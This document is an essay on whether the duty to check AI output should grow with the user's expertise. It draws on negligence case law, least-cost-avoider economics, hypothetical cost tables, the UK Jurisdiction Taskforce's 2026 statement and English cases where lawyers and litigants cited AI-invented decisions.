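# Should the burden of checking AI output scale with the user's expertise?

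## What it means to check AI output, and what it costs different users

AI systems sometimes give wrong answers, and a person who acts on one can lose money, a lawsuit or their health. The verification burden is the work of checking an AI output before acting on it, plus the loss someone bears if nobody checks. Courts and legislatures now have to decide who carries this burden. One view is that it should grow with the user's expertise, so that a lawyer must check a legal answer more carefully than a shopkeeper must.

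Suppose an AI system answers a question about rent deposits by citing an appeal court decision that would settle the point, but the decision does not exist. A lawyer who gets this answer cites the case in a brief. A tenant suing without a lawyer (a self-represented litigant) gets the same answer and cites the case in her court papers. An employee at a letting agency also gets it and copies it into a letter to a customer, who then drops a good claim. Mistakes like the lawyer's and the tenant's are common. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a count of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material.

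The developer is the company that built the AI system and offers it to others. The letting agency is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. The lawyer is an expert user, someone trained or licensed in the field the output concerns, and the tenant is a lay user, someone without training in that field. (A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a rash is a lay user for that question.) The agency's customer did not use the AI system, so she is an injured third party. The lawyer's client is another if the case fails. If the agency had put a chatbot on its website and the customer had typed the question herself, she would be a lay user and the agency would still be the deployer.

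### Three kinds of check

"Checking the answer" can refer to very different tasks, such as finding out whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, or whether the advice fits the facts.

It is easy to check whether a cited case exists. Anyone who can type its name into a database of court records can do it, and the Free Law Project, the American organisation for which Hicks writes, builds free tools for this. The tenant needs no legal training, but she does need to know that an AI system can invent a decision complete with a name, a court and a date, since otherwise she has no reason to look. She can learn this from a warning.

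Somebody has to read a real decision to find out whether it supports the claim. A text search will show whether a quoted sentence appears in it, but it takes training to tell the ground of a decision from a judge's passing remark, or to notice that a later court has superseded the ruling. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed material ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the case names would have exposed the ten fabricated cases but not the other errors. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes another kind of error in the same database, in which lawyers cite real cases that are out of date.

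Checking whether a decision fits the user's case is harder still. The decision may be real, current and correctly described, but concern commercial leases, or a claim that the tenant is a month too late to bring. Searching a database won't reveal this, because the person checking has to know which facts matter. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay written with AI tools, distinguishes between not knowing what a good answer would look like and having no signal that something has gone wrong. A lay user has both problems here. The essay offers no measurements, but the distinction is sound. The missing signal is the worse problem, because a person who knows she lacks the expertise can at least ask someone.

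Checking takes more effort when the work requires more judgement. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks from financial services through four AI models and scored the results. Testing whether a cited passage occurs in the source document took no judgement, and a script could do it. Ahuja argues that for work that is mostly judgement, checking an answer takes nearly as much effort as producing it.

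Most people already know that generative AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, and 70% said it does so at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 25% described comparing the output with another source. Another 11% said they check when something looks off, though an invented court decision usually does not. These are self-reports, and some people who compare sources may not have mentioned it. Respondents disliked general statements that AI errs and preferred being told to check, and some wanted to know how. "Look this case up here" would help the tenant more than another notice that AI can make mistakes.

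### Four things that could grow with expertise

The proposal that the burden should scale with expertise is really several proposals, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

A user's expertise might determine whether they have a duty to check at all, in which case the lawyer would have one and the tenant would not. Or everyone might have a duty, with expertise determining how thorough the check must be, so that the tenant need only confirm that a cited case exists while the lawyer must read it. The standard of care is the legal term for the level of caution the law demands of a person in a given situation. Thoroughness also covers how much of the output a person checks. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that a lawyer who samples the opening paragraphs of an AI-drafted brief may be worse off for it, because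 a run of correct text builds trust just before a fabrication appears. They derive this from a simulated brief and a deliberately simplified mathematical model of one component of a language model, so it shows how spot-checking could fail but not how often it does.

A third version gives everyone the same duty to check but varies the penalty for failing. If the lawyer and the tenant both fail to check, the court fines the lawyer but only warns the tenant, because the lawyer is more culpable for the failure.

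The share of the loss is how much of the damage the developer, the deployer, the user and the victim each pay for. Colorado's legislature has settled part of this directly. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that the state's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination actions.

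Even if a court excuses the tenant from any duty to check AI output and any penalty for not checking, she can still end up worse off than the lawyer, because she bears any loss that nobody compensates.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the check < error rate × chance of detecting the error × loss if the error goes through

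This resembles a formula from American negligence law. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) credits Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* with the first explicit cost-benefit test for assigning liability. Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. For AI output, the comparison also has to include the chance that checking will catch a mistake, because a person can check diligently and still miss it.

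Extra checking can catch more errors and still not be worthwhile. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, defines the best level of care as the one that minimises the cost of care plus expected losses. In his example, expected losses are 15 with no care. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces them to 10, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and reduces them to 8, for a total of 14, so moderate care is best.

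The figures in the next table are hypothetical. They show how much each check saves per answer on average, if there is a loss of 1,000 whenever someone acts on a wrong answer. In the bottom row, every error is an invented source.

| Check | Cost | Share of errors caught | Saving at a 10% error rate | Saving at a 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check by an expert user | 20 | 95% | 95 | 4.75 |
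| Full check by a lay user | 200 | 30% | 30 | 1.50 |
| Existence check by either | 5 | 90% | 90 | 4.50 |

At a 10% error rate, the expert should check, because spending 20 saves 95. The lay user would spend 200 to save 30, so a rule requiring her to check would waste 170 each time. She would be better off buying the expert's check at any price below 95. The existence check is worthwhile for both users, even if only half the errors are invented sources, because it would still save 45 at a cost of 5.

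A detection rate of 95% is generous. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted. The expert's check would still be worthwhile at that rate, since it would save 44, and it would break even at a detection rate of 20%.

The error rate matters far more. At 0.5%, no check in the table is worthwhile, though the existence check falls short by only half a unit. With a loss of 1,000, the expert's check stops being worthwhile once the error rate drops below about 2.1%, and the existence check below about 0.56%. The lay user's full check would be worthwhile only if two answers in three were wrong. Higher stakes make the cheaper checks worthwhile again. If the loss is 10,000, the expert's check saves 47.50 and the existence check saves 45, even at the low error rate, while the lay user still spends 200 to save 15.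 So a duty based on this test would vary with the system's reliability and the size of the stakes as well as the user's training.

Two things keep people from applying the formula themselves. First, errors often harm someone other than the person who could check for them. The letting agency's employee saves time by not looking up the case, and the customer bears any resulting loss. For the same reason, injurers in Shavell's model take no care when they face no liability. Second, the tenant doesn't know the system's error rate or her own chance of spotting a mistake, and she can learn almost nothing about either from a single answer.

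### The least-cost avoider

*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), by the law professors Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, proposed a way around the second difficulty. Under Hand's test, a judge or jury must decide whether a precaution was worth its cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court decide only which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on the result, and make that party bear the loss. They called this party the "cheapest cost avoider", also known as the "least-cost avoider".

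A developer has an obvious claim to the title because it can measure error rates over millions of answers and spread the cost of one repair across all of them. Calabresi and Hirschoff note in a footnote that a safety device that costs $100 and prevents ten accidents costs only $10 per accident. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a developer spends 5 million on matching every cited case against court records before an answer goes out, and that this halves the errors. If 5 million people each receive one answer that matters, the repair costs 1 per answer. At the 0.5% error rate it saves 2.50 per answer, so it is worth its cost even in conditions where no user's check would be.

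The same reasoning appears in other fields. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials in a university course, favours having a named tutor check the materials before release rather than leaving this to students, particularly in large courses, where the tutor's effort is spread over the most students. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that every reader of a scientific paper has to verify it again, so slightly reducing that work at the source helps them all. A developer can also reduce how much its users have to check. In Ahuja's tests, a reviewer had to inspect 100% of a tool's output when it gave no confidence levels for its answers, and 49% when it had to give them and cite its sources. The remaining errors stayed within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. But when the models summarised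 real financial filings, their stated confidence was almost no help in telling which statements were right.

A warning alone may not justify shifting the burden of checking from the developer to the user. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a drug that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. Warning patients does little good, since a patient cannot tell whether she is the one and may have no other drug to take, whereas the maker can look for a safer product. If the maker supplies a test that identifies the patients at risk, and substitutes exist, the patient may be better placed than the maker to avoid the harm. A notice that AI can make mistakes is like the bare warning, while a working link from each cited case to the court's record is much more like the test. A tenant who ignored the link would have a weaker complaint.

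Still, the developer is not best placed to make every check. It can find out whether a case exists, but it has not seen the lease and does not know when the tenant moved out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports an apparent and growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that AI developers, rather than users or operators, are the least-cost avoiders. But the paper does not argue the point itself, and it is about insurance for the developers of the most advanced AI, so it is weak support for relieving a lawyer of a lookup that costs 5.

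Freeing any capable party from all responsibility is also risky. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If a careless victim can recover nothing, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution and count on the victim to spend $50, which wastes $45. A developer whose users carry the whole duty to check is in the injurer's position. If users instead have no responsibility, they can create waste by skipping inexpensive checks because someone else will pay for the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to the whole chain of companies behind an AI system: where several parties can each reduce the harm, one that faces no liability will tend to under-invest in preventing it. In Shavell's example, total costs are 14 if only victims take care, 13 if only injurers do, and 11 if both do. The best amount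 of care for each party depends on what the other can do and at what cost, so setting the lawyer's or the tenant's duty requires some view of what the developer could have repaired.

The letting agency's customer could do nothing, because she never knew an AI system was involved. As a general rule, Calabresi and Hirschoff would let a victim in her position recover from either the maker or the user of the product. They would then let whichever one paid claim the money back from the other, if the other could have avoided the loss more cheaply.

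## How negligence law adjusts the duty of care to skill

If the letting agency's customer sued over the claim she dropped, she would probably sue in negligence, the area of private law that compensates people for harm caused by carelessness. She would have to prove that the agency owed her a duty to take care, that its employee took less care than the law required (breach), that she would have kept her claim if he had looked up the case (causation), and that dropping it lost her money (loss). Proving the duty could be difficult because English and American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility for the advice. A patient injured by bad advice would be in a stronger position. The employee's skill matters mainly to breach, where the court decides how much care was enough.

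### The reasonable person

Courts measure care against what a reasonable person would have done. The usual authority is *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837. Menlove stacked hay near the edge of his land. Decaying hay heats up and can catch fire, and people warned him several times over five weeks that the stack was dangerous, but he said he would "chance it". The hay caught fire and destroyed two of his neighbour's cottages. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. The court rejected that test because people's judgement is "as variable as the length of the foot" and the test would give no rule at all.

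Honest trust in a chatbot would not excuse a lay user who harmed someone else, just as acting on his own best judgment did not excuse Menlove. But Menlove had clearer warnings, since people had told him that his own haystack was dangerous, while the user may have seen only a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later defended the objective standard on practical grounds, citing the "impossibility of nicely measuring a man's powers and limitations" (quoted in Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2016). *Personalizing Negligence Law*, the paper that quotes him, describes tailored standards as the exception in negligence law. Courts may expect less of children and of people with physical disabilities, but not of adults with poor judgement, and when they adjust the standard for skill, they mostly raise it.

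### Skill raises the standard

The leading English case on professionals is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a relaxant drug, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury to compare the doctor with "the ordinary skilled man exercising or professing to have that special skill" (quoted in the case note *Professional to use Skilled Persons Ordinary Care*). A doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is not negligent merely because other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

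In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a court may reject professional opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis, though it will rarely do so with doctors. The Privy Council had already rejected a common practice among solicitors in *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984). Solicitors acting for a mortgage lender in Hong Kong had followed the local custom of handing over the loan money in return for the other side's promise to deliver the documents, and the other side's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council found the lender's solicitors negligent, even though nearly all Hong Kong solicitors did the same, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

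Under *Bolam*, a lawyer's duty to check AI output depends heavily on what other competent lawyers do. If they open every case an AI system cites, a lawyer who doesn't is in breach. If they come to rely on a research tool that links each citation to the court record, a lawyer who does no separate lookup may be safe. But in the earlier hypothetical figures, with 10,000 at stake and an error rate of 0.5%, looking up a case cost 5 and prevented an expected loss of 45. Even if the whole profession skipped that check, it would have trouble defending the habit under *Bolitho*.

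American law reaches similar results. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarise the common law, and courts often follow them. Section 299A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* requires anyone practising a profession or trade to use the skill and knowledge normal among its members in good standing, unless they claim to have more or less. Section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)*, in its volume on physical and emotional harm, covers people outside the professions too. If someone has more skill or knowledge than most people, the court takes that into account when deciding whether they were careful enough.

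Even a retired nurse could therefore be liable if she passes an AI-suggested dose to a neighbour and misses an error that her training should have helped her catch. Section 12 also covers knowledge of AI. A software engineer knows that language models invent citations, and a court could count that against him even though he is a layperson on questions of law.

English courts distinguish between the skill a professional advertises and the knowledge he actually has. In *Wimpey Construction v Poole* (1984), the judge declined to hold a firm to a higher standard just because it had advertised exceptional skill. But a professional's actual knowledge could still count against him, even if an ordinary colleague would not have had it.

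### Inexperience rarely lowers it

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp-post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a qualified driver but halved the friend's damages because he was partly at fault. According to the case summary *Nettleship v Weston*, Lord Justice Megaw preferred a fixed standard to "the vagaries of a fluctuating standard". *Video Three Exploration*, a University of Cambridge teaching handout, notes that he compared the learner with a young surgeon and a newly qualified solicitor. Australian courts for a time expected less of a learner when the injured person was supervising her, but the High Court of Australia abandoned that exception in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008).

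Lord Denning, another of the judges in *Nettleship*, admitted that the learner was not morally at fault. He still thought she should bear the loss because she was insured, as the law requires of drivers. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a tenant with a chatbot, who has no comparable insurance and might have to pay any damages herself.

*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986) applied the same approach to a junior doctor. The doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so a monitor gave misleading readings and the baby received too much oxygen. The majority in the Court of Appeal held that the standard depends on the post a doctor fills, whatever the doctor's own experience. One judge dissented, because he thought it unfair to blame beginners for lacking skills they had taken the post to acquire. The junior doctor escaped liability all the same,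 because he had asked a senior colleague to check his work. The senior doctor missed the mistake and was negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.)

Asking a supervisor to check the work gives a beginner a realistic way to meet a high standard of care. A trainee solicitor who cannot judge an AI system's legal analysis can give it to her supervisor, say where it came from and ask for a check. If the supervisor then approves it without checking it properly, most of the blame moves to the supervisor. Asking the AI system the same question again would not protect the trainee in this way.

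### The standard depends on the task

English courts can measure professionals and trainees against a recognised role. For people working outside any profession, the courts usually base the standard on the task. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a new handle to his back door, and a visiting tradesman fell when it came off in his hand. The Court of Appeal compared the householder with a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, rather than a paid professional, and did not consider his own level of skill. He had done what a competent amateur would do, so the tradesman lost. The court added that some work is so specialised, and so dangerous when it goes wrong, that a careful householder would hire an expert.

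*James v Butler* (2005) shows how little room this leaves for mistakes on easy tasks. Butler was putting up a conservatory for James. He turned a screw by hand to hold a rafter, then went to fetch a screwdriver. A strut fell and injured James's eye. The trial judge applied the standard of a general labourer and excused Butler, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. According to the trade magazine *Building*, the judges held that the standard depends on the type of activity, not the category of person doing it. They compared Butler with a reasonably skilled DIY enthusiast, and almost any handyman could have tightened that screw.

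If a man uses an AI system to draft a letter for a neighbour in a rent dispute, a court applying *Wells* would ask what a competent amateur would have done. No one has settled what that means for legal letters, but looking up a cited case in a free database is easy, and a court could reasonably expect it. It would be less likely to expect him to see that the case was about commercial leases. If the neighbour instead asked for her insulin dose and he passed on the chatbot's number, comparing him with other amateurs would not help him, because a careful amateur would have sent her to a doctor or pharmacist.

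Courts elsewhere have held amateurs to stricter standards. In a case described by the Advertiser, an Irish newspaper, a farmer had replaced the glass in a door. The court held him to the skill of a "reasonably competent tradesman", though not to a professional glazier's knowledge of the latest regulations. In a New Zealand case that ended in 1958, summarised on lawreports.nz, an occupier without technical skill had to obtain good technical advice and follow it. A lay user might argue that the AI system was his technical adviser. The argument would be stronger if the system had a good record on that kind of question and he knew about the record when he relied on it.

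*Philips v William Whiteley* (1938) adds the question of what the injured person agreed to. A woman had her ears pierced by a jeweller and developed an abscess. The judge held that a jeweller need not take a surgeon's precautions, and that a customer who wants a surgeon's skill must go to a surgeon. Someone who says "I'm not a lawyer, and a chatbot wrote this" is in a similar position to the jeweller. The letting agency is not in that position, because its customer didn't know that AI was involved and so never chose to accept the risk. The letter's fluent legal prose may even have led her to think a lawyer had written it.

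All of these cases concern harm to other people. A tenant who loses her own lawsuit has not been negligent towards herself, because nobody owes themselves a duty of care. If she sues the AI's developer, however, her failure to check its output may reduce her damages.

### When a skilled user stands between the maker and the harm

American product law has two rules under which a maker can rely on other people's expertise instead of warning everyone directly. The learned intermediary rule lets a drug maker meet its duty to warn by giving the doctor the information needed to protect the patient. The rule takes its name from *Sterling Drug v Cornish* (1966), in which a woman's eyesight suffered after she took a drug containing chloroquine. The federal appeals court reasoned that a properly warned doctor can watch for early symptoms and stop the treatment. The company lost because it had not warned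 doctors adequately.

The sophisticated user rule relieves manufacturers of the duty to warn trained users about dangers their trade already knows. In *Johnson v American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician said that he had developed lung disease after heating pipes that contained a common refrigerant, which gives off a toxic gas at high temperatures. The Supreme Court of California rejected his claim that the manufacturer should have warned him. Trained technicians knew, or should have known, of the danger, and it made no difference whether he personally did. The rule applies the same professional standard, but uses it to limit the injured person's claim.

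Both rules could help a developer that sells a specialised tool to hospitals or law firms. The RISE Act, an American bill, would build on the same idea for AI that licensed professionals use. Even then, the developer would need to show that the professional knew or should have known of the particular danger. A lawyer should know by now that AI systems invent cases, but unless the developer tells her, she may have no way of knowing that one tool often misses recent rulings from a particular court.

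Neither rule fits a chatbot sold directly to the public. No doctor or lawyer stands between the tenant and the developer, and she doesn't work in a trade that trains its members about the danger. American courts have hesitated to protect drug makers in comparable situations. In *Perez v Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a company that advertised a contraceptive directly to women could not rely on the learned intermediary rule alone. A chatbot developer could reply that most people know AI makes mistakes, but many of them may not know that it can invent a court decision.

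### The argument for a personal standard

Courts already sort people into broad groups, such as doctors and amateur carpenters. Some economists and lawyers think courts should go further and set a separate standard for each person. The economic case follows from Shavell's model of accidents, in which people who can take care at lower cost should take more of it. If a court cannot observe those costs and sets one standard for everyone, skilled people have no reason to do more than the standard requires, and some unskilled people will fall short and pay damages instead.

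The earlier hypothetical figures show how this would work for AI output. The error rate is 10%, half of the errors are invented cases, and an error causes someone else a loss of 1,000. Without any check, the expected loss is 100. An existence check costs 5 and reduces the expected loss to 55. An expert's full check costs 20 and reduces it to 5. A lay user's full check costs 200 and reduces it only to 70, so it is never worth making. The example also assumes that anyone who falls below the standard pays for the errors that get through.

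| Standard the court sets | Total cost when the user is an expert | Total cost when the user is a lay person | Who bears the lay user's remaining 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check for the expert, existence check for the lay user | 25 | 60 | The victim |
| Existence check for both | 60 | 60 | The victim |
| Expert's full check for both | 25 | 60 | The lay user |

Setting a low standard for both users wastes 35 on every answer the expert handles, while a high standard for both wastes nothing in this example. The lay user can't meet the high standard, so she makes the cheap check and bears the loss from any errors it misses. Choosing between the top and bottom rows therefore decides who bears the loss from the lay user's mistakes.

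The choice of standard also affects whether she gets help. Suppose she could hire an expert to check the answer for 40, which would bring the total cost down from 60 to 45. Under the high standard she would hire the expert, since 40 is less than the 60 she would otherwise expect to pay. Under the personal standard she spends 5 and owes nothing more, so she has no reason to hire anyone. This assumes she knows the figures and could pay damages, but many lay users don't know them and couldn't pay.

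Ben-Shahar and Porat want courts to use data about the individual, and call the result the "reasonable you" standard. Their most useful distinction is between a person's skill at preventing harm and the risk the person creates. If a safety device is expensive and only technically skilled drivers can use it well, it may make sense to require only those drivers to use it. A driver with poor eyesight is more dangerous at any speed, so she should drive more slowly. Someone with little skill who also creates a high risk wouldn't have to use the device, but would have to take other precautions.

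Lay users of AI are often in that position. They are bad at checking legal analysis, which is a reason not to demand it of them. But because they are also more likely to ask a badly framed question or act on a wrong answer, there is reason to expect precautions they can manage, such as looking up the case or asking a professional before passing the advice to someone else. The tenant could therefore be excused from an expert's check and still be required to take these precautions.

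One objection, which Holmes shared, is that skill is expensive to prove. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that courts now have far more information, including the kinds of data insurers use. An AI provider's records might show how often a user had asked about tenancy law and whether she usually opened the sources, but searching them would make every lawsuit more expensive and reveal a great deal about her. A professional licence is much easier to check. The cost of proof is therefore a strong reason against measuring each lay user's ability, but hardly a reason against expecting more of a lawyer than of a tenant.

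A personal standard could also reward people for staying ignorant. If training increases what the law expects, a letting agency might prefer not to train its staff to check citations. Under a uniform standard, training makes compliance easier, and Ben-Shahar and Porat acknowledge that current law encourages people to become more skilled at preventing harm. One remedy, suggested by *Wilsher*, is for the court to ask what someone in the employee's post should know, so that an agency gains nothing by keeping its staff untrained. This works less well for private individuals because they hold no post.

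The hardest objection to lowering the standard for unskilled people is that their victims would bear the loss. The letting agency's customer loses the same amount whether a solicitor or a clerk on his first day misled her, and excusing the clerk would leave her to pay for his inexperience. Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that fairness requires more care from people who create unusual risks, which would protect victims, but they concede that personal standards might expose some victims to more physical danger. Their case for raising the standard for skilled or dangerous people is convincing. If the standard is also lowered for unskilled people, someone else needs to compensate the victim, and the developer or deployer is the obvious candidate whenever it could have avoided the error more cheaply.

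### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects of professionals

Few English cases have tested these principles on AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version of its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but the taskforce says English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*.

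The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no need for a new kind of liability. Professionals must use AI with reasonable care and skill, as they would any other tool, and a court will hear expert evidence on what a competent professional would have done. What counts as reasonable will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", a phrase Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes when discussing medical claims. This applies the *Bolam* test with AI use as one of the circumstances, and Clyde & Co expects the test to stay central.

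The taskforce expects professionals to check an AI system's output, and also to investigate the system before using it for clients, make sure that someone has tested it for the task, and be able to explain in broad terms how it works. A professional who does not oversee the output is likely to be negligent. For example, the taskforce says that a barrister who leaves invented cases in written submissions will have breached the duty of care and may be in contempt of court (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026, *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*).

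Less obvious errors will probably cause harder disputes. Perrault, a solicitor writing in the Law Gazette, gives the example of a contract clause that looks sound but weakens the client's position. She expects courts to ask whether a reasonably competent solicitor using AI tools would have noticed the problem before acting on the output. Under that test, the duty to check grows with expertise, but only covers errors that a competent colleague would have caught.

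Professionals may also be negligent for failing to use AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists the taskforce's examples, including a radiologist who does not use a highly effective system for finding tumours that was available at a reasonable price. If she uses it, she must oversee its output, though it may be better than she is at the task. Clyde & Co notes this tension and relies on *Bolam*, under which the test is still whether a responsible and logical body of professional opinion would support what she did.

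For users who aren't professionals, the important addition to the final version is a section on contributory negligence, the rule that reduces a claimant's damages if her own carelessness contributed to her loss. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks commercial users are more likely than others to have their damages reduced, but an ordinary user could too if the danger was obvious. In the taskforce's example, a driver who follows an AI system's suggested route across soft tidal sands, despite knowing of the hazard, would recover less for the stuck vehicle.

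The invented case in the tenant's AI answer is a different kind of hazard, because she can't spot it by reading the answer. Her lack of training might also help her more as a claimant than as a defendant. *Negligence and Accommodation* (2017) argues that courts generally judge defendants by a fixed standard and claimants by a more personal one. If that is right, the law already makes some allowance for lay users who sue over a bad answer, but not for those who harm someone else.

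But the tenant also has to show that the developer was at fault, and the taskforce's conclusions are less favourable to her on that point. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker reports that the developer of a narrow-purpose application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough. A lay user is more likely to have a general chatbot than a specialised legal tool. The tenant's best answer is that developers can easily foresee people asking a chatbot about their rent deposits.

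Sometimes nobody in the chain will have been careless. In an example from Clyde & Co, a clinician reasonably relies on an AI system that turns out to be wrong, and the claim against the clinician fails because there was no breach. The patient might turn to the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but the taskforce thinks that pure software probably falls outside it. An NHS patient could also claim against the hospital trust, which cannot delegate its duty to its patients. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. These duties are rare, so a client whose solicitor reasonably relied on a wrong AI answer would usually have to bear the loss, unless their contract promised more than reasonable care.

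## Lawyers, accountants and unrepresented taxpayers before English courts

Lawyers owe their clients reasonable care and owe the court a duty not to mislead it. A judge can enforce the duty to the court without proof of loss, and it also binds people who conduct their own cases. English judges have seen barristers, solicitors, accountants and taxpayers cite court decisions that do not exist or give false accounts of real ones. So far they have held everyone to the same duty to check, but how much they blame a person for failing depends on that person's training and knowledge.

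### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp and Johnson (2025) ruled on two cases that other judges had referred to them because of the lawyers' conduct.

Mr Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. The official reference number she gave for one of them belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him, when the statute only allows it to. The council's solicitor couldn't find the cases, brought in a barrister to help with the search, and wrote twice to Ayinde's solicitors at Haringey Law Centre, a charity. In a reply drafted by Ayinde's barrister, the solicitors called the problem "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain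 it.

A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. This was a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay for expense their conduct caused.

The barrister denied using AI for her research. Sharp and Johnson thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. They did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was extremely junior and seemed to be working beyond her competence, and partly because questions remained about the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred her to her regulator. They also referred the solicitor who ran the law centre, because he had done too little once the council told him about the cases. They cleared the paralegal (an assistant without a solicitor's qualification), who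 had asked the barrister for copies and passed everything to her supervisor. The barrister's inexperience did not excuse her breach, as with the learner driver in *Nettleship*, but it reduced the punishment.

In the other case, Mr Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank. He did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it in a witness statement without checking it. A judicial assistant checked 45 citations in their papers and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the other 27 did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The solicitor's own barrister told the court that relying on a lay client's research was "the very last thing any solicitor should do".

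Sharp and Johnson accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were false. That ruled out contempt, which requires a person to know that the material is false or to have no honest belief that it is true. They still referred him to his regulator, although he had already reported himself. Al-Haroun, the lay user whose mistake the solicitor had passed on to the court, apologised, and they took no action against him because the hearing was about the lawyers. *Qatar National Bank Beats £89M Claim Over Share Deal* (Dourou, 2025) reports that he lost his claim later that month, after a judge noted his "hallucinatory" references.

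The duty that Sharp and Johnson described is simple. A lawyer who uses AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, and must do the same when relying on someone else's AI research. If a lawyer fails, the court can respond with:

- public criticism, which will rarely be enough by itself
- an order to pay costs
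- striking out the case, which ends it without a trial
- referral to the lawyer's regulator
- contempt proceedings
- referral to the police, in extreme cases, for perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment

A self-represented litigant has no regulator and cannot face a wasted costs order. The other sanctions can all apply to her.

Later judges have applied the duty to lawyers strictly. In *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (Grimshaw, 2026), a solicitor of some thirty years' standing had filed a paralegal's research in a small claim about the return of goods. The paralegal had used a tool made for lawyers, the research assistant in the firm's case-management software. One of the documents still contained the note "your client was a litigant in person". The judge accepted that the solicitor was genuinely sorry, but called the failure "inexcusable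 on the part of a professionally qualified lawyer" because the simplest of checks would have exposed the errors.

### Taxpayers who did not know how to check

Taxpayers can challenge HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, in the First-tier Tribunal, and either side can then appeal to the Upper Tribunal. Many taxpayers bring these cases without a lawyer.

Sharp and Johnson summarise an early example, *Harber v HMRC* (2023), in an appendix. Mrs Harber appealed against a penalty for failing to tell HMRC that she owed capital gains tax on a property. She gave the tribunal the names, dates and summaries of nine earlier decisions in favour of taxpayers, which she said had come from a friend in a solicitor's office. None of the decisions was genuine. When the tribunal asked whether an AI system had produced them, she said it was possible, but she couldn't see that it mattered, since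 other decisions must have made the same point.

She then asked, reasonably, how the tribunal could be confident that HMRC's cases were real. The tribunal replied that HMRC had supplied the full judgments, and that anyone could also find them on free public websites. Mrs Harber hadn't known that those websites existed. The hypothetical figures used earlier treated looking up a case as no greater a burden for a lay user than for an expert, which is true only if the lay user knows where to look.

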